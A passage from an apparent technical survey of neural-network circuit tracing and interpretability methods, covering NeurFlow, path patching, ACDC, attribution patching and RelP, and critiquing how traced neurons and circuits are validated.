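where *T*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the contribution of neuron *i* to target *j* and the sum covers all of the target's core neurons. The drawback is that NeurFlow measures each neuron's effect on the target above it instead of on the class score. A chain of strong local connections need not affect the final answer, as in the example of the hiker and the boulder.

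For single neurons, the correlation between the shortcut's score and the actual change in the target's patches after removal was above 0.6 in every layer. It fell as Cao and colleagues removed larger groups, as we would expect if neurons interact. Their core sets also nearly always beat 100 random sets of the same size. With so many possible sets, 100 random draws show only that the core sets are better than chance, though Cao and colleagues present the result as evidence that they are near-optimal.

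Comparing the core neurons with those that have the largest weights is a more demanding test. In ResNet50, removing the 16 core neurons changed about four more of the target's 50 patches than removing the 16 neurons with the largest weights to the target. In GoogLeNet, the advantage was less than one patch.

NeurFlow then sorts the core neurons into groups. It first divides each neuron's 50 patches into clusters according to how the network responds to them. A neuron that responds to both wheels and windows, for example, might have one cluster for each. It then combines similar clusters from different neurons. The neurons those clusters came from form a group, and one neuron can belong to several groups.

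The link between groups in neighbouring layers is the sum of the connection strengths between their neurons. Because these strengths can be positive or negative, strong opposing connections can cancel and make two groups appear unrelated.

Cao and colleagues tested fidelity on 50 ImageNet classes by masking either the core neurons or all the others, then repeating this with random sets of the same size. Masking the core neurons in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while masking random neurons there had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones. The core neurons included 72% of those chosen by an earlier critical-pathways method in ResNet50 and 79% in GoogLeNet. That method selects neurons important to the class output, so NeurFlow's local connections seem to lead mostly to neurons that matter for that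 output.

The groups can also help explain errors. On photographs that ResNet50 wrongly labelled "bee", Cao and colleagues found active groups for pink petals and green backgrounds. Masking these groups changed the probabilities drastically, and the network no longer labelled the photographs "bee". Masking random neurons made almost no difference.

### Merging layers that respond alike

*Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) describes a coarser method called TRACER. It replaces parts of the input with a neutral value, records how each layer responds, and merges neighbouring layers whose responses are nearly the same. For one handwritten digit, this reduced eight recorded layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, to four nodes.

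Diallo and colleagues used the redundancy they found to design smaller networks. The smallest had about 60,000 parameters instead of 11.7 million, and its accuracy was 99.48% instead of 99.64%. However, TRACER does not identify individual neurons. It also measures the size of an effect by the absolute change, so it can't distinguish helping from hindering.

### What a comparison would need to test

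| Method | Direction | What it scores | Sign of effects | Interventions or gradients | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection cuts | Backward | One neuron at a time | Kept, but only helpful neurons become targets | Interventions on weights | About 3 hours for 100 images (ResNet50V2) |
| Effective path | Backward | One connection at a time | Only positive contributions | Neither | 68 seconds per image (ResNet-50) |
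| Influential neuron path | Forward | A growing set, one neuron per layer | Signed score, but only the highest kept | Gradients | About 1 second per image |
| NeurFlow | Backward | One neuron at a time, grouped afterward | Kept in connection strengths | Gradients | 2,500 gradient steps per target neuron |
| TRACER | Forward | Whole layers | Lost | Interventions on the input | Grows with the number of interventions |

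None of the five papers compares its method with any of the other four. The methods' computing requirements were measured on different hardware and networks, so only large differences are meaningful. None of the methods combines joint scoring with a search that can revise its choices. The influential neuron path comes closest, but its score can be high for neurons that do nothing.

The closest direct tests used language models. Nikankin and colleagues scored every connection individually, then built circuits with either a greedy search that worked backward from the output or an integer linear program that found the connected circuit with the highest total score for its size. On validation data, the program used alone gave the better result in only 5 of 12 comparisons. In early experiments, its circuits had much higher total scores than the greedy ones but were hardly more faithful to the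 full model. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores are the problem, since even a perfect search can't recover interactions that the individual scores leave out.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) changes the scores instead. Its method samples sets of attention heads, replaces their activations with those from another prompt, and can hold some later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate. Heads from sets with large effects are more likely to be sampled again. The sets start large to reveal joint effects, then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest.

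In GPT-2 small's two-name task, scoring heads individually ranked the backup heads above the main ones, at 0.74 against 0.14. Holding later heads fixed reversed the order, with the backup heads at 0.60 and the main ones at 1.16. Across three language models, training with shrinking sets beat training with single heads on every measure. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues say only that their method does at least as well as exact scores for single heads.

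These results suggest that an analyst would gain more from better scores than from a better search, but neither experiment used an image classifier. A test on one could run the connection-cut trace and a joint method on the same images, with the same number of neurons per layer, then remove each method's selection and compare how the margin changes on new images. To separate the effect of scoring from the effect of search, the test would also need a method that scores neurons individually but searches over complete selections, and one that scores them jointly but chooses layer by layer.

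## How is backward tracing done in transformers?

Most of the recent work on tracing studies language models, which are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP neurons work on each token separately. At the end, the model turns the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

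Because of skip connections, each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a signal can pass through any layer or go around it. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers. If each layer fed only the next, there would be one route through the network. With skip connections there are 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, before we count separate heads and neurons.

This also changes how an analyst cuts a connection. In LeNet, the analyst can set the connection's own weights to zero. In a transformer, every later component reads the same running total, so the analyst edits only the copy that one receiver reads, replacing the sender's contribution with another value, usually the sender's output on a different text.

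### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching to test how one attention head affects another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. It uses a reference input, whose output the analyst wants to explain, and a counterfactual input for comparison:

1. Run the network on both inputs and store the activations.
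2. Give the first component on the chosen path its counterfactual value.
3. Recompute the next component on the path with this one changed signal, keeping all its other inputs at their reference values.
4. Repeat until the path reaches the output, then subtract the original output from the new one.

For a network with two layers, *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub>, and a skip connection around each, the output is

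$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own copy, so the analyst can change one without changing the other three. Suppose *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) = 2*x* and *f*<sub>1</sub>(*u*) = −ReLU(*u* − 1), with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. The output for the reference input is −2 + 2 + 1 = 1.

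| Path that receives the counterfactual input | New output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *x* → *f*<sub>0</sub> → *f*<sub>1</sub> → output | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | +2 |
| *x* → *f*<sub>1</sub> → output | −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 | +1 |
| *x* → *f*<sub>0</sub> → output | −2 + 0 + 1 = −1 | −2 |
| *x* → output | −2 + 2 + 0 = 0 | −1 |
| Both paths through *f*<sub>0</sub> | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

*f*<sub>0</sub> helps by 2 directly and hinders by 2 through *f*<sub>1</sub>, so it seems to do nothing when patched as a whole. Patching the two paths separately shows both effects.

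Pearl calls the change produced along selected routes a path-specific effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that, in a system without randomness, the patched output is exactly the output used to define this effect. Patching a component along all its routes at once gives what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect through that component.

They use path patching mainly to test explanations. The analyst lists the paths that are supposed to matter, patches all the others, and measures how much the model's loss changes. One test concerned how a language model predicts repeated text, such as "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In the usual explanation, one head labels each token with the token before it, and a later head finds the token labelled "N" and copies it. In a small transformer with two attention layers, this explained only 28.2% of the later heads' effect. Adding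 paths through first-layer heads that read the current token raised the figure to 48.6%.

Those percentages use absolute differences, so they don't show direction. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examine a single text, they keep the sign. They measure the loss, so a rise means the patched path was helping.

### Working back from "greater than"

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching to trace backward. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. They measured the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7 percentage points. In the counterfactual text, the war starts in 1701. On this text, a component that normally favours years after 1732 favours years after 1701, so patching in that output pushes the model toward wrong answers.

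They began at the output and patched the direct path to it from each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. MLP layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) and one attention head had the largest effects, so the next step targeted these. To find what MLP 10 depends on, they patched each earlier component along two routes at once, one through MLP 10 straight to the output and one through MLP 10 and then MLP 11. Continuing backward, they found that MLPs 8 and 9 rely on seven attention heads, which read the start year.

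The procedure of Hanna and colleagues closely resembles the trace of Ahmad and colleagues, but it lets each change travel only along routes inside the circuit found so far. This is an improvement because the effects measured in Ahmad and colleagues' trace include changes outside the traced graph.

Separating the routes also revealed the importance of MLP 8, which a test of direct routes alone would have ranked low. Patching its direct route to the output reduced performance by 14%, but patching its routes through later MLPs reduced it by 39%. For MLP 10, the direct route accounted for 56% and the indirect one for 16%.

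They then patched the direct contributions of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons one at a time. Most had almost no effect. No single neuron can compute "greater than", because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of raised and lowered years, while the right pattern depends on the start year. Together, the ten most important neurons roughly computed "greater than". The model kept nearly 90% of its performance when the real start year reached it only through the circuit.

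### ACDC

Tracing by hand takes many experiments, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with every connection between heads, MLPs and the output, about 32,000 in GPT-2 small, and works from output to input:

1. Take the next component, beginning with the output.
2. Replace the signal on one connection into it with that connection's value on a counterfactual text.
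3. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the full model. If the mismatch has grown by less than a threshold *τ*, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other connections, then move one component back.

Unlike the trace of Ahmad and colleagues, ACDC keeps rejected connections removed during all later tests. The order of the tests can therefore affect the result, as it did in one experiment.

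ACDC measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* stands for the full model's probabilities and *q* for those of the reduced model, the divergence and the rule for dropping a connection are

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}} < \tau$$

Conmy and colleagues also tried dropping connections whose absolute effect on the score was below a threshold, but this worked worse on the sentences about John and Mary. Both rules can keep both helpful and harmful connections without distinguishing between them.

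Suppose the full model gives "John" a probability of 80% and "Mary" 20%. Cutting a helpful connection lowers "John" to 60%, and cutting a harmful one raises it to 93%. The divergence is about 0.09 in both cases, so with a threshold of 0.05, ACDC keeps both connections. The analyst can then find out which connections help and which harm by cutting each kept connection once in the full model and recording how the margin changes. This takes little time because few connections remain. For the "greater than" task, ACDC kept only 68, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand.

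Pruning often removes the harmful connections. ACDC needed a very small threshold to find the heads that lower the right name's score. When it used the margin instead of the divergence, it didn't find them at all, because removing them improves the margin.

The example suggests one reason the threshold matters so much. When a helpful and a harmful connection roughly cancel, ACDC can drop both from the circuit. With a threshold of 0.1, it drops whichever of the two it tests first. Cutting the other then brings the probability of "John" back to about 83%, close to the original 80%, so the divergence falls and ACDC drops that connection too.

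### Why gradients replaced patching one connection at a time

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. This is feasible for 32,000 connections, but not for the connections between individual neurons in a larger model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, which gives about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It runs the model once on the original text and once on the counterfactual text, then makes one backward pass to find how sensitive the output is to each signal. For a signal *e*, the estimate is

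$$\text{effect} \approx (e_{\text{counterfactual}} - e_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial e}$$

The sign of a score means the same as the sign of a measured effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes edge attribution patching, which then takes the absolute value of each connection's score and keeps the connections with the largest values. This mixes helpful and harmful connections, but the analyst can separate them without further runs because the signs are available before this step.

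The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the signal changes. In the two-layer example, *f*<sub>1</sub> receives 3 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual one. Its slope at 3 is −1, so the estimated effect of replacing its whole input is +3. The real effect is +2, because *f*<sub>1</sub> is flat for inputs below 1.

Syed and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects in a small model that completes documentation for computer code. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and tended to be about double their size. The method also fails completely if the output is the KL divergence from the full model. Before any change, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every connection.

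Even so, on two of three tasks, their method was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. They recommend using gradients to narrow down the connections and then running ACDC on those that remain.

Later versions average the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that this is meant to make the circuits more faithful, but it does not always work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters. Circuits found with averaged gradients retained 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while those found with ACDC retained 79% to 99%.

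### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the speed of attribution patching but change the backward pass. They borrow rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used earlier to find neurons behind toxic responses. The forward pass stays the same. During the backward pass, RelP treats certain quantities as constants:

| Operation | What the backward pass does |
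|---|---|
| Normalization, which divides activations by their overall size | Holds the divisor fixed |
| Attention, which takes a weighted sum over earlier tokens | Holds the attention weights fixed |
| Activation function, such as SiLU | Holds its multiplying factor fixed |
| Multiplication of two signals | Halves the gradient |

The activation function SiLU multiplies its input *x* by a factor *σ*(*x*) between 0 and 1. At *x* = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, so multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. If the factor is treated as a constant, the gradient is 0.88 and its product with the input equals the output, 1.76.

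Halving prevents double counting. If signals of 3 and 4 are multiplied to give 12, the ordinary gradient credits each signal with the whole 12, for a total of 24. RelP credits each with 6, so the total is 12. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this rule keeps the total score the same from layer to layer.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the scores on 100 pairs of sentences about two people, comparing them with the effects of real patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with those effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement over ordinary gradients was smaller for attention outputs.

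The fixed quantities also limit what RelP can find. If a neuron matters only because it changes which earlier token a head attends to, RelP gives it no credit, because it holds the attention weights fixed. Holding the normalization fixed also excludes the part of self-repair that comes from normalization. A RelP score is therefore closer to a neuron's contribution than to the effect of cutting the neuron.

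### Which numbers count as neurons?

Arora and colleagues used RelP to trace individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP layer in this model computes 14,336 neuron activations, then combines them into 4,096 outputs, which it adds to the residual stream. They say earlier comparisons used these outputs as the "neurons". Tracing the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They suggest that this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which pushes training toward giving separate neurons separate jobs. Each output is a weighted sum of all the neurons, so nothing pushes training toward giving a single output its own meaning.

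This may explain why Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had obtained a much less encouraging result with the same backward rules. They needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of a grammatical behaviour in Pythia-70M, whereas about 100 features from an auxiliary network explained most of it. But the two studies also used very different models.

### Subject and verb in Llama

Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and measured the margin between the two verb forms. They scored the neurons, set all but the highest-scoring ones to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

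Circuits of about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on faithfulness and completeness, the standard tests of a circuit, when tested in the original model with no quantities held fixed. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten and generally gave larger circuits. RelP still did better when the search used no counterfactual sentences and multiplied each activation by its gradient instead. This version suits ordinary text, where a matching counterfactual is often hard to write.

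In the figure of 200, the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts twice. The circuit includes no attention heads, because all the heads keep running while the researchers ablate neurons. The result therefore shows that few MLP neurons are needed when all the attention heads are running, not that 200 neurons are sufficient on their own.

The positions of the neurons suggest how the computation proceeds. At the subject, the strongest neurons are mostly in the middle layers, and several respond to plural nouns. At the last word before the verb, they are mostly in the final layers and respond to verb forms and pronouns. Attention has to carry information about grammatical number from the subject to this later word, but the neuron circuit does not show that step.

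To connect the neurons, Arora and colleagues calculate how much of the output reaches it through each link. For a source neuron *s* and a target neuron *t*,

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{contribution of } s \text{ to } t}{\text{activation of } t} \times \text{contribution of } t \text{ to the output}$$

This formula handles a case that the connection-cut trace missed. In the earlier example network, *g*<sub>3</sub> raises the score by suppressing the distracting neuron *h*<sub>3</sub>. On the first image, *h*<sub>3</sub> has an activation of 1 and contributes −1.5 to the score, and *g*<sub>3</sub> contributes −1 to *h*<sub>3</sub>. The flow is (−1 / 1) × (−1.5) = +1.5, so *g*<sub>3</sub> correctly counts as helpful.

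The researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and kept the links with the largest flows, whether positive or negative. Measuring only direct links worked better than including routes through other neurons. But preserving just over 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 links, far too many for a person to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

The second test used the version of the model trained to follow instructions. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced the sum of the five highest next-token scores back through the network. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit and found 257 others that scored high in the trace.

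From these, they picked 23 neurons whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers fitted the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

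This supports the idea that the model computes the state before the capital. But choosing 23 of 257 neurons by their descriptions makes the circuit look tidier than it is. Multiplying an activation by −4 may also produce activation patterns that never normally occur in the model.

A test of one "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because it covered all 50 questions in the set and used only multipliers from 0 to 2. Scaling this neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state (such as from "Austin" to "Texas") on most of the questions.

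The choice of output may have affected which neurons the trace found. Tracing from the sum of five scores, unlike tracing from a margin, credits neurons that raise all five equally. This could be one reason the same 12 neurons kept appearing.

Arora and colleagues treat hindering neurons differently across experiments. Their list for subject-verb agreement includes hindering neurons, which have negative scores, such as one in the last layer with −0.138. For the capitals circuit, they keep only neurons whose score is at least +0.5% of the total output, which excludes every hindering neuron. In the worked network, such a rule would keep *g*<sub>3</sub>, which has a score of +1.5, but remove *h*<sub>3</sub>, the only neuron through which *g*<sub>3</sub> acts.

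In their study of addition, they gave the model 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that matter only for certain answers. One neuron in the last layer lowered the traced output when the sum ended in 2 and had almost no effect otherwise. A filter for positive scores would have missed it. Helpful neurons with such specific roles were more common.

### Signed links in models of cells

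*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) keeps the sign of every link. It studies Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Its units are features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list with only a few entries active at once.

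Kendiukhov traced effects forward by setting each source feature to zero, running the remaining layers, and recording how every later feature changed. He repeated this on 200 cells and divided each later feature's average change by its standard deviation to get a ratio called *d*. He counted a link if *d* was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change had the same sign in more than 70% of the cells.

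The main run on Geneformer tested 120 source features and found 52,116 links, of which 80.1% were negative. Across all four runs, the negative share ranged from 65% to 89%. A negative link means that the later feature weakened when the source was removed, so the source had been supporting it, even though Kendiukhov calls these links "inhibitory". For example, removing a feature for DNA repair weakened a later feature for the structures that separate chromosomes during cell division (*d* = −3.47). In the minority of links called "excitatory", the source had been suppressing the later feature.

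Most of the links are therefore supportive, and Kendiukhov concludes that the features mainly carry information that later features depend on. Some of the suppression may come from the autoencoders rather than the models. The autoencoders allow only 32 active features at each position, so when one drops out, another usually takes its place, and the first appears to have been suppressing it.

The threshold is also a poor guide to the size of a link. With 200 cells, a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to a *t*-value of about 7, so these links are unlikely to be due to chance. But *d*, like *t*, is higher when a change is more consistent across cells, so even a tiny change can pass if it is consistent enough. The 120 source features were also the best-annotated in their layers and may not be typical.

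A link that supports a later feature may not support the model's output, because the later feature may itself hinder that output. To find out, an analyst would have to choose one prediction, such as the activity of a particular gene, and measure the effect on it. The links also poorly predict what happens in real cells. When Kendiukhov compared them with experiments that reduce the activity of genes, the links predicted the direction of the change correctly 56.4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

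## How are traced neurons validated, and what did the tests find?

Kendiukhov could check his links against laboratory experiments, but most traces have no such outside evidence. Researchers instead test the traced neurons on the network itself. They silence those neurons, or silence everything else, and measure how the output changes. Some score heat maps built from the neurons. Others train networks whose mechanism they already know and check whether a tracing method can recover it.

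### Silencing the traced neurons

If a network needs the neurons traced as necessary for a class, masking them should make it fail on that class. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt, using ten ImageNet classes. They traced each class, ranked the necessary neurons in each layer by effect, and masked a growing share of them, starting with the highest-ranked. Then they measured accuracy on test images of the same class.

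Masking fewer than 20% of the necessary neurons sharply reduced accuracy in all four networks. The drop was clearest in smaller networks such as ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. Masking half of the necessary neurons removed at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average. This implies that the full graphs cover at most about 8% of a network, and the top 20% of each graph at most about 1.5%.

This is good evidence that the networks depend on a small group of neurons. But Ahmad and colleagues don't report what happens when they mask the same number of random neurons, so some of the drop may come from losing that many neurons, regardless of which ones. Masking random neurons would probably do much less harm, since it had little effect in the NeurFlow experiments on one late layer of GoogLeNet. Ahmad and colleagues mask neurons in every layer at once, however, and the damage can build up from layer to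 layer.

Random neurons are also an easy baseline to beat, because a trace can only select neurons that are active on images of the class, and zeroing an active neuron disturbs a network more than zeroing an inactive one. A stricter control would mask neutral neurons whose average activations are similar to those of the traced neurons.

The test also doesn't show whether the neurons matter for one class in particular. In LeNet, the graphs for "3" and "8" contain the same three channels of the first convolutional layer. Masking those channels would make the network worse at recognizing both digits, and probably the other eight.

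Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this kind of collateral damage in language models. Let *m* be the average margin of the right answer over a wrong one, *N* the full network, *N* ∖ *C* the network with circuit *C* ablated, and ∅ the network with every candidate component ablated. They call the effect of removing the circuit "kill":

$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

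A kill of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything. They then remove the same circuit while the model performs other tasks, and subtract the average damage there:

$$\text{net}(C) = \min\{1, \text{kill}(C)\} - \text{average over other tasks of } \max\{0, \text{kill}_j(C)\}$$

Suppose removing a circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.1 and 0.3 on two others. Its net score is 0.9 minus the average of the other two, or 0.7. If the other two values were 0.9 and 1.0, the net score would be −0.05, and the circuit would be general machinery that all three tasks rely on.

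A silencing test on one task at a time would have rated attribution patching with averaged gradients among the best methods for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The method matched the best ones on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three of the five. It kept ranking the same attention heads highest for different tasks, and the overlap between its lists was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching.

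### Heat maps built from the graph

Ahmad and colleagues also compared the heat maps built from their graphs with those from other methods. They built their maps using the necessary neurons in the last convolutional layer and scored the maps on stability and on faithfulness to the network's prediction.

For stability they used the local Lipschitz estimate, which compares how much the map changes with how much the image changes:

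$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert s(x) - s(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the heat map for image *x*, *x*′ is a slightly altered copy of the image, and the double bars stand for the size of a difference (the square root of the sum of squares). If noise changes the image by 2 and the map by 1, the ratio is 0.5. A lower ratio means the map is more stable. According to their supplement, Ahmad and colleagues added white noise with a mean of 0.1 and repeated this ten times for each image.

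Their maps had by far the lowest estimates in every comparison, each against seven or eight competing methods. The comparisons covered LeNet on handwritten digits, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the four networks trained on ImageNet.

This doesn't prove that the maps are right, because a map that never changes has a perfect Lipschitz estimate of zero but explains nothing. The comparison is also fair only if all the maps are on a common scale, since dividing every value in a map by ten divides its estimate by ten.

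Resolution probably contributes too. The last convolutional layer of an ImageNet classifier divides the image into a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, which largely averages out noise in single pixels. Most of the competing methods give every pixel its own value. Grad-CAM, an established method that also builds its maps from the last convolutional layer, would be a fairer comparison, but Ahmad and colleagues did not include it.

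For faithfulness they used iterative removal of features (IROF). A program divides the image into patches of similar colour and ranks the patches by their average importance in the heat map. It replaces the most important patch with its mean colour, then the next, and records the probability of the class each time. With *p*<sub>*k*</sub> for the probability after *k* replacements, the score is the area above the curve, averaged over *n* images:

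$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{area above}\left(\frac{p_k(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}\right)_{k=0,\dots,K}$$

Suppose an image has three patches. If replacing them one at a time in one map's order lowers the probability to 40%, 20% and 10% of its original value, the area above the probability curve is 1.85. If another map's order lowers it to 90%, 80% and 10%, the area is 0.75. The patches the network relied on came sooner in the first map's order.

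On LeNet and on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, the traced maps scored higher than those from most other methods and about the same as those from excitation backpropagation, which passes the score back through positive weights. On ImageNet, all methods scored about the same. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that theirs is the only method with both the highest stability and the highest faithfulness, though its advantage on ImageNet is only in stability.

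The tie with excitation backpropagation is less impressive than it looks. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) lists that method among several that give the same map after the network's weights are randomized. Such a map can't show what the network learned. It may still do well on IROF by marking the main object, since covering the object usually lowers the probability of its class.

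Khakzar and colleagues therefore tested their own heat maps by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. The maps changed, as they should. Ahmad and colleagues report no such check. This kind of check would serve the same purpose as the random-network baseline that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

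Khakzar and colleagues also note that the network never saw images with replaced patches in training, so its output may change only because the image looks strange. They therefore removed the most important pixels from the training images as well, retrained the network, and checked whether accuracy fell. A method is less likely to pass this test for the wrong reason, but the test requires training a new network for every method and every share of pixels removed.

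Both scores also cover only the upper part of the graph, because an error in a lower layer would not change a heat map that uses the last convolutional layer.

### Keeping only the circuit

Silencing a circuit tests whether the network needs it. The reverse test keeps the circuit, ablates everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

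$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m*(*C*) is the margin when only the circuit runs normally. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network.

Completeness asks whether the circuit leaves out anything that could also do the job. A common way to measure it is to apply the same formula to the rest of the network:

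$$f(N \setminus C) = \frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value near 0 means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so the circuit is complete. Kill is simply 1 minus this number. (The name is unfortunate, because completeness of path contributions meant that they add up to the change in the output.)

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. In the earlier example *z* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) with *a* = *b* = 1, keeping only *a* gives *z* = 1, so the circuit containing *a* alone has a faithfulness of 1. But it leaves out *b*, which also gives *z* = 1 when kept on its own.

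Ahmad and colleagues do not report a test that keeps only the traced graph, but we can run one by hand on the worked network. On the first image, the graph consists of *g*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>. With everything else set to zero, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> both equal 2 and the score is 6, compared with 3.5 in the full network. The score with everything ablated is 0, so faithfulness is 6 / 3.5 = 1.71. Faithfulness exceeds 1 because the graph leaves out *h*<sub>3</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>, which lower the score in the full network.

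*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that changing only the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### A pathway the network never used

Khakzar and colleagues found a more serious problem with image classifiers. Some earlier work had looked for critical pathways by pruning, which means searching for a small set of neurons that preserves the output. Let *a* be the list of all activations and *m* a mask of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each neuron. The search minimizes

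$$\text{loss}\big(F(x),\, F(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{with at most } \kappa \text{ ones in } m$$

where *F*(*x*) is the original output and *F*(*x*; *m* ⊙ *a*) is the output with the mask in place. A pathway that solves this problem well is faithful by construction. Khakzar and colleagues showed that it can still have nothing to do with how the network processed the image.

The trouble comes from neurons that output zero on the image, which they call dead. Take a network with inputs *a* = *b* = 1 and

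$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a), \quad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \quad y = u + v$$

In the full network, *u* is 1 and *v* is 0, so the whole score of 1 comes through *a* and *u*. If we silence *a* and *u*, nothing suppresses *v* any more, so it rises to 1 and the score is again 1. The pathway from *b* through *v* is therefore perfectly faithful, although *v* was silent in the original run.

Here, the original activations show which pathway produced the original score, but faithfulness and kill don't. Both pathways have a faithfulness of 1. Both also have a kill of 0, because removing *a* and *u* leaves the score at 1, and so does removing *b* and *v*.

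To show that this happens in real networks, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately looks for irrelevant pathways:

1. Estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by its gradient and ignoring the sign.
2. Remove the neuron with the smallest effect, but skip neurons that are currently at zero.
3. Estimate the effects again, since removing a neuron can wake others, and repeat until few enough remain.

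One test used 1,000 images and removed neurons from VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, until 10% were left. The resulting pathways gave the same response as the full network, even though about 69% of their neurons had been dead in the full network.

Because an algorithm designed to fail doesn't show that ordinary pruning fails, a further test used a published method. This method gives every neuron an adjustable gate and trains the gates to preserve the output while closing as many as possible. When all gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been dead. When the gates started at random values, the selected pathways matched the originally active neurons much less closely. The method's earlier success may therefore have depended on the gates' starting values.

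Khakzar and colleagues then generated images that excite each pathway most strongly. For a photograph of figs, pathways chosen by how much each neuron contributed to the output still produced recognizable figs with 98% of the neurons removed. Most pruned pathways produced images close to noise. These pictures are persuasive, but they cover only a few examples.

They propose selecting neurons by contribution, which excludes any neuron at zero because it contributes nothing. Connection cuts have the same safeguard, because cutting the connections of a silent ReLU neuron changes nothing. In the example, a backward trace finds *u* and then *a*. It cuts only the connection from *a* to *u*, so *v* stays silent and the score falls to 0. Because selecting by contribution always excludes dead neurons, their absence is no evidence that the rest of a trace is right.

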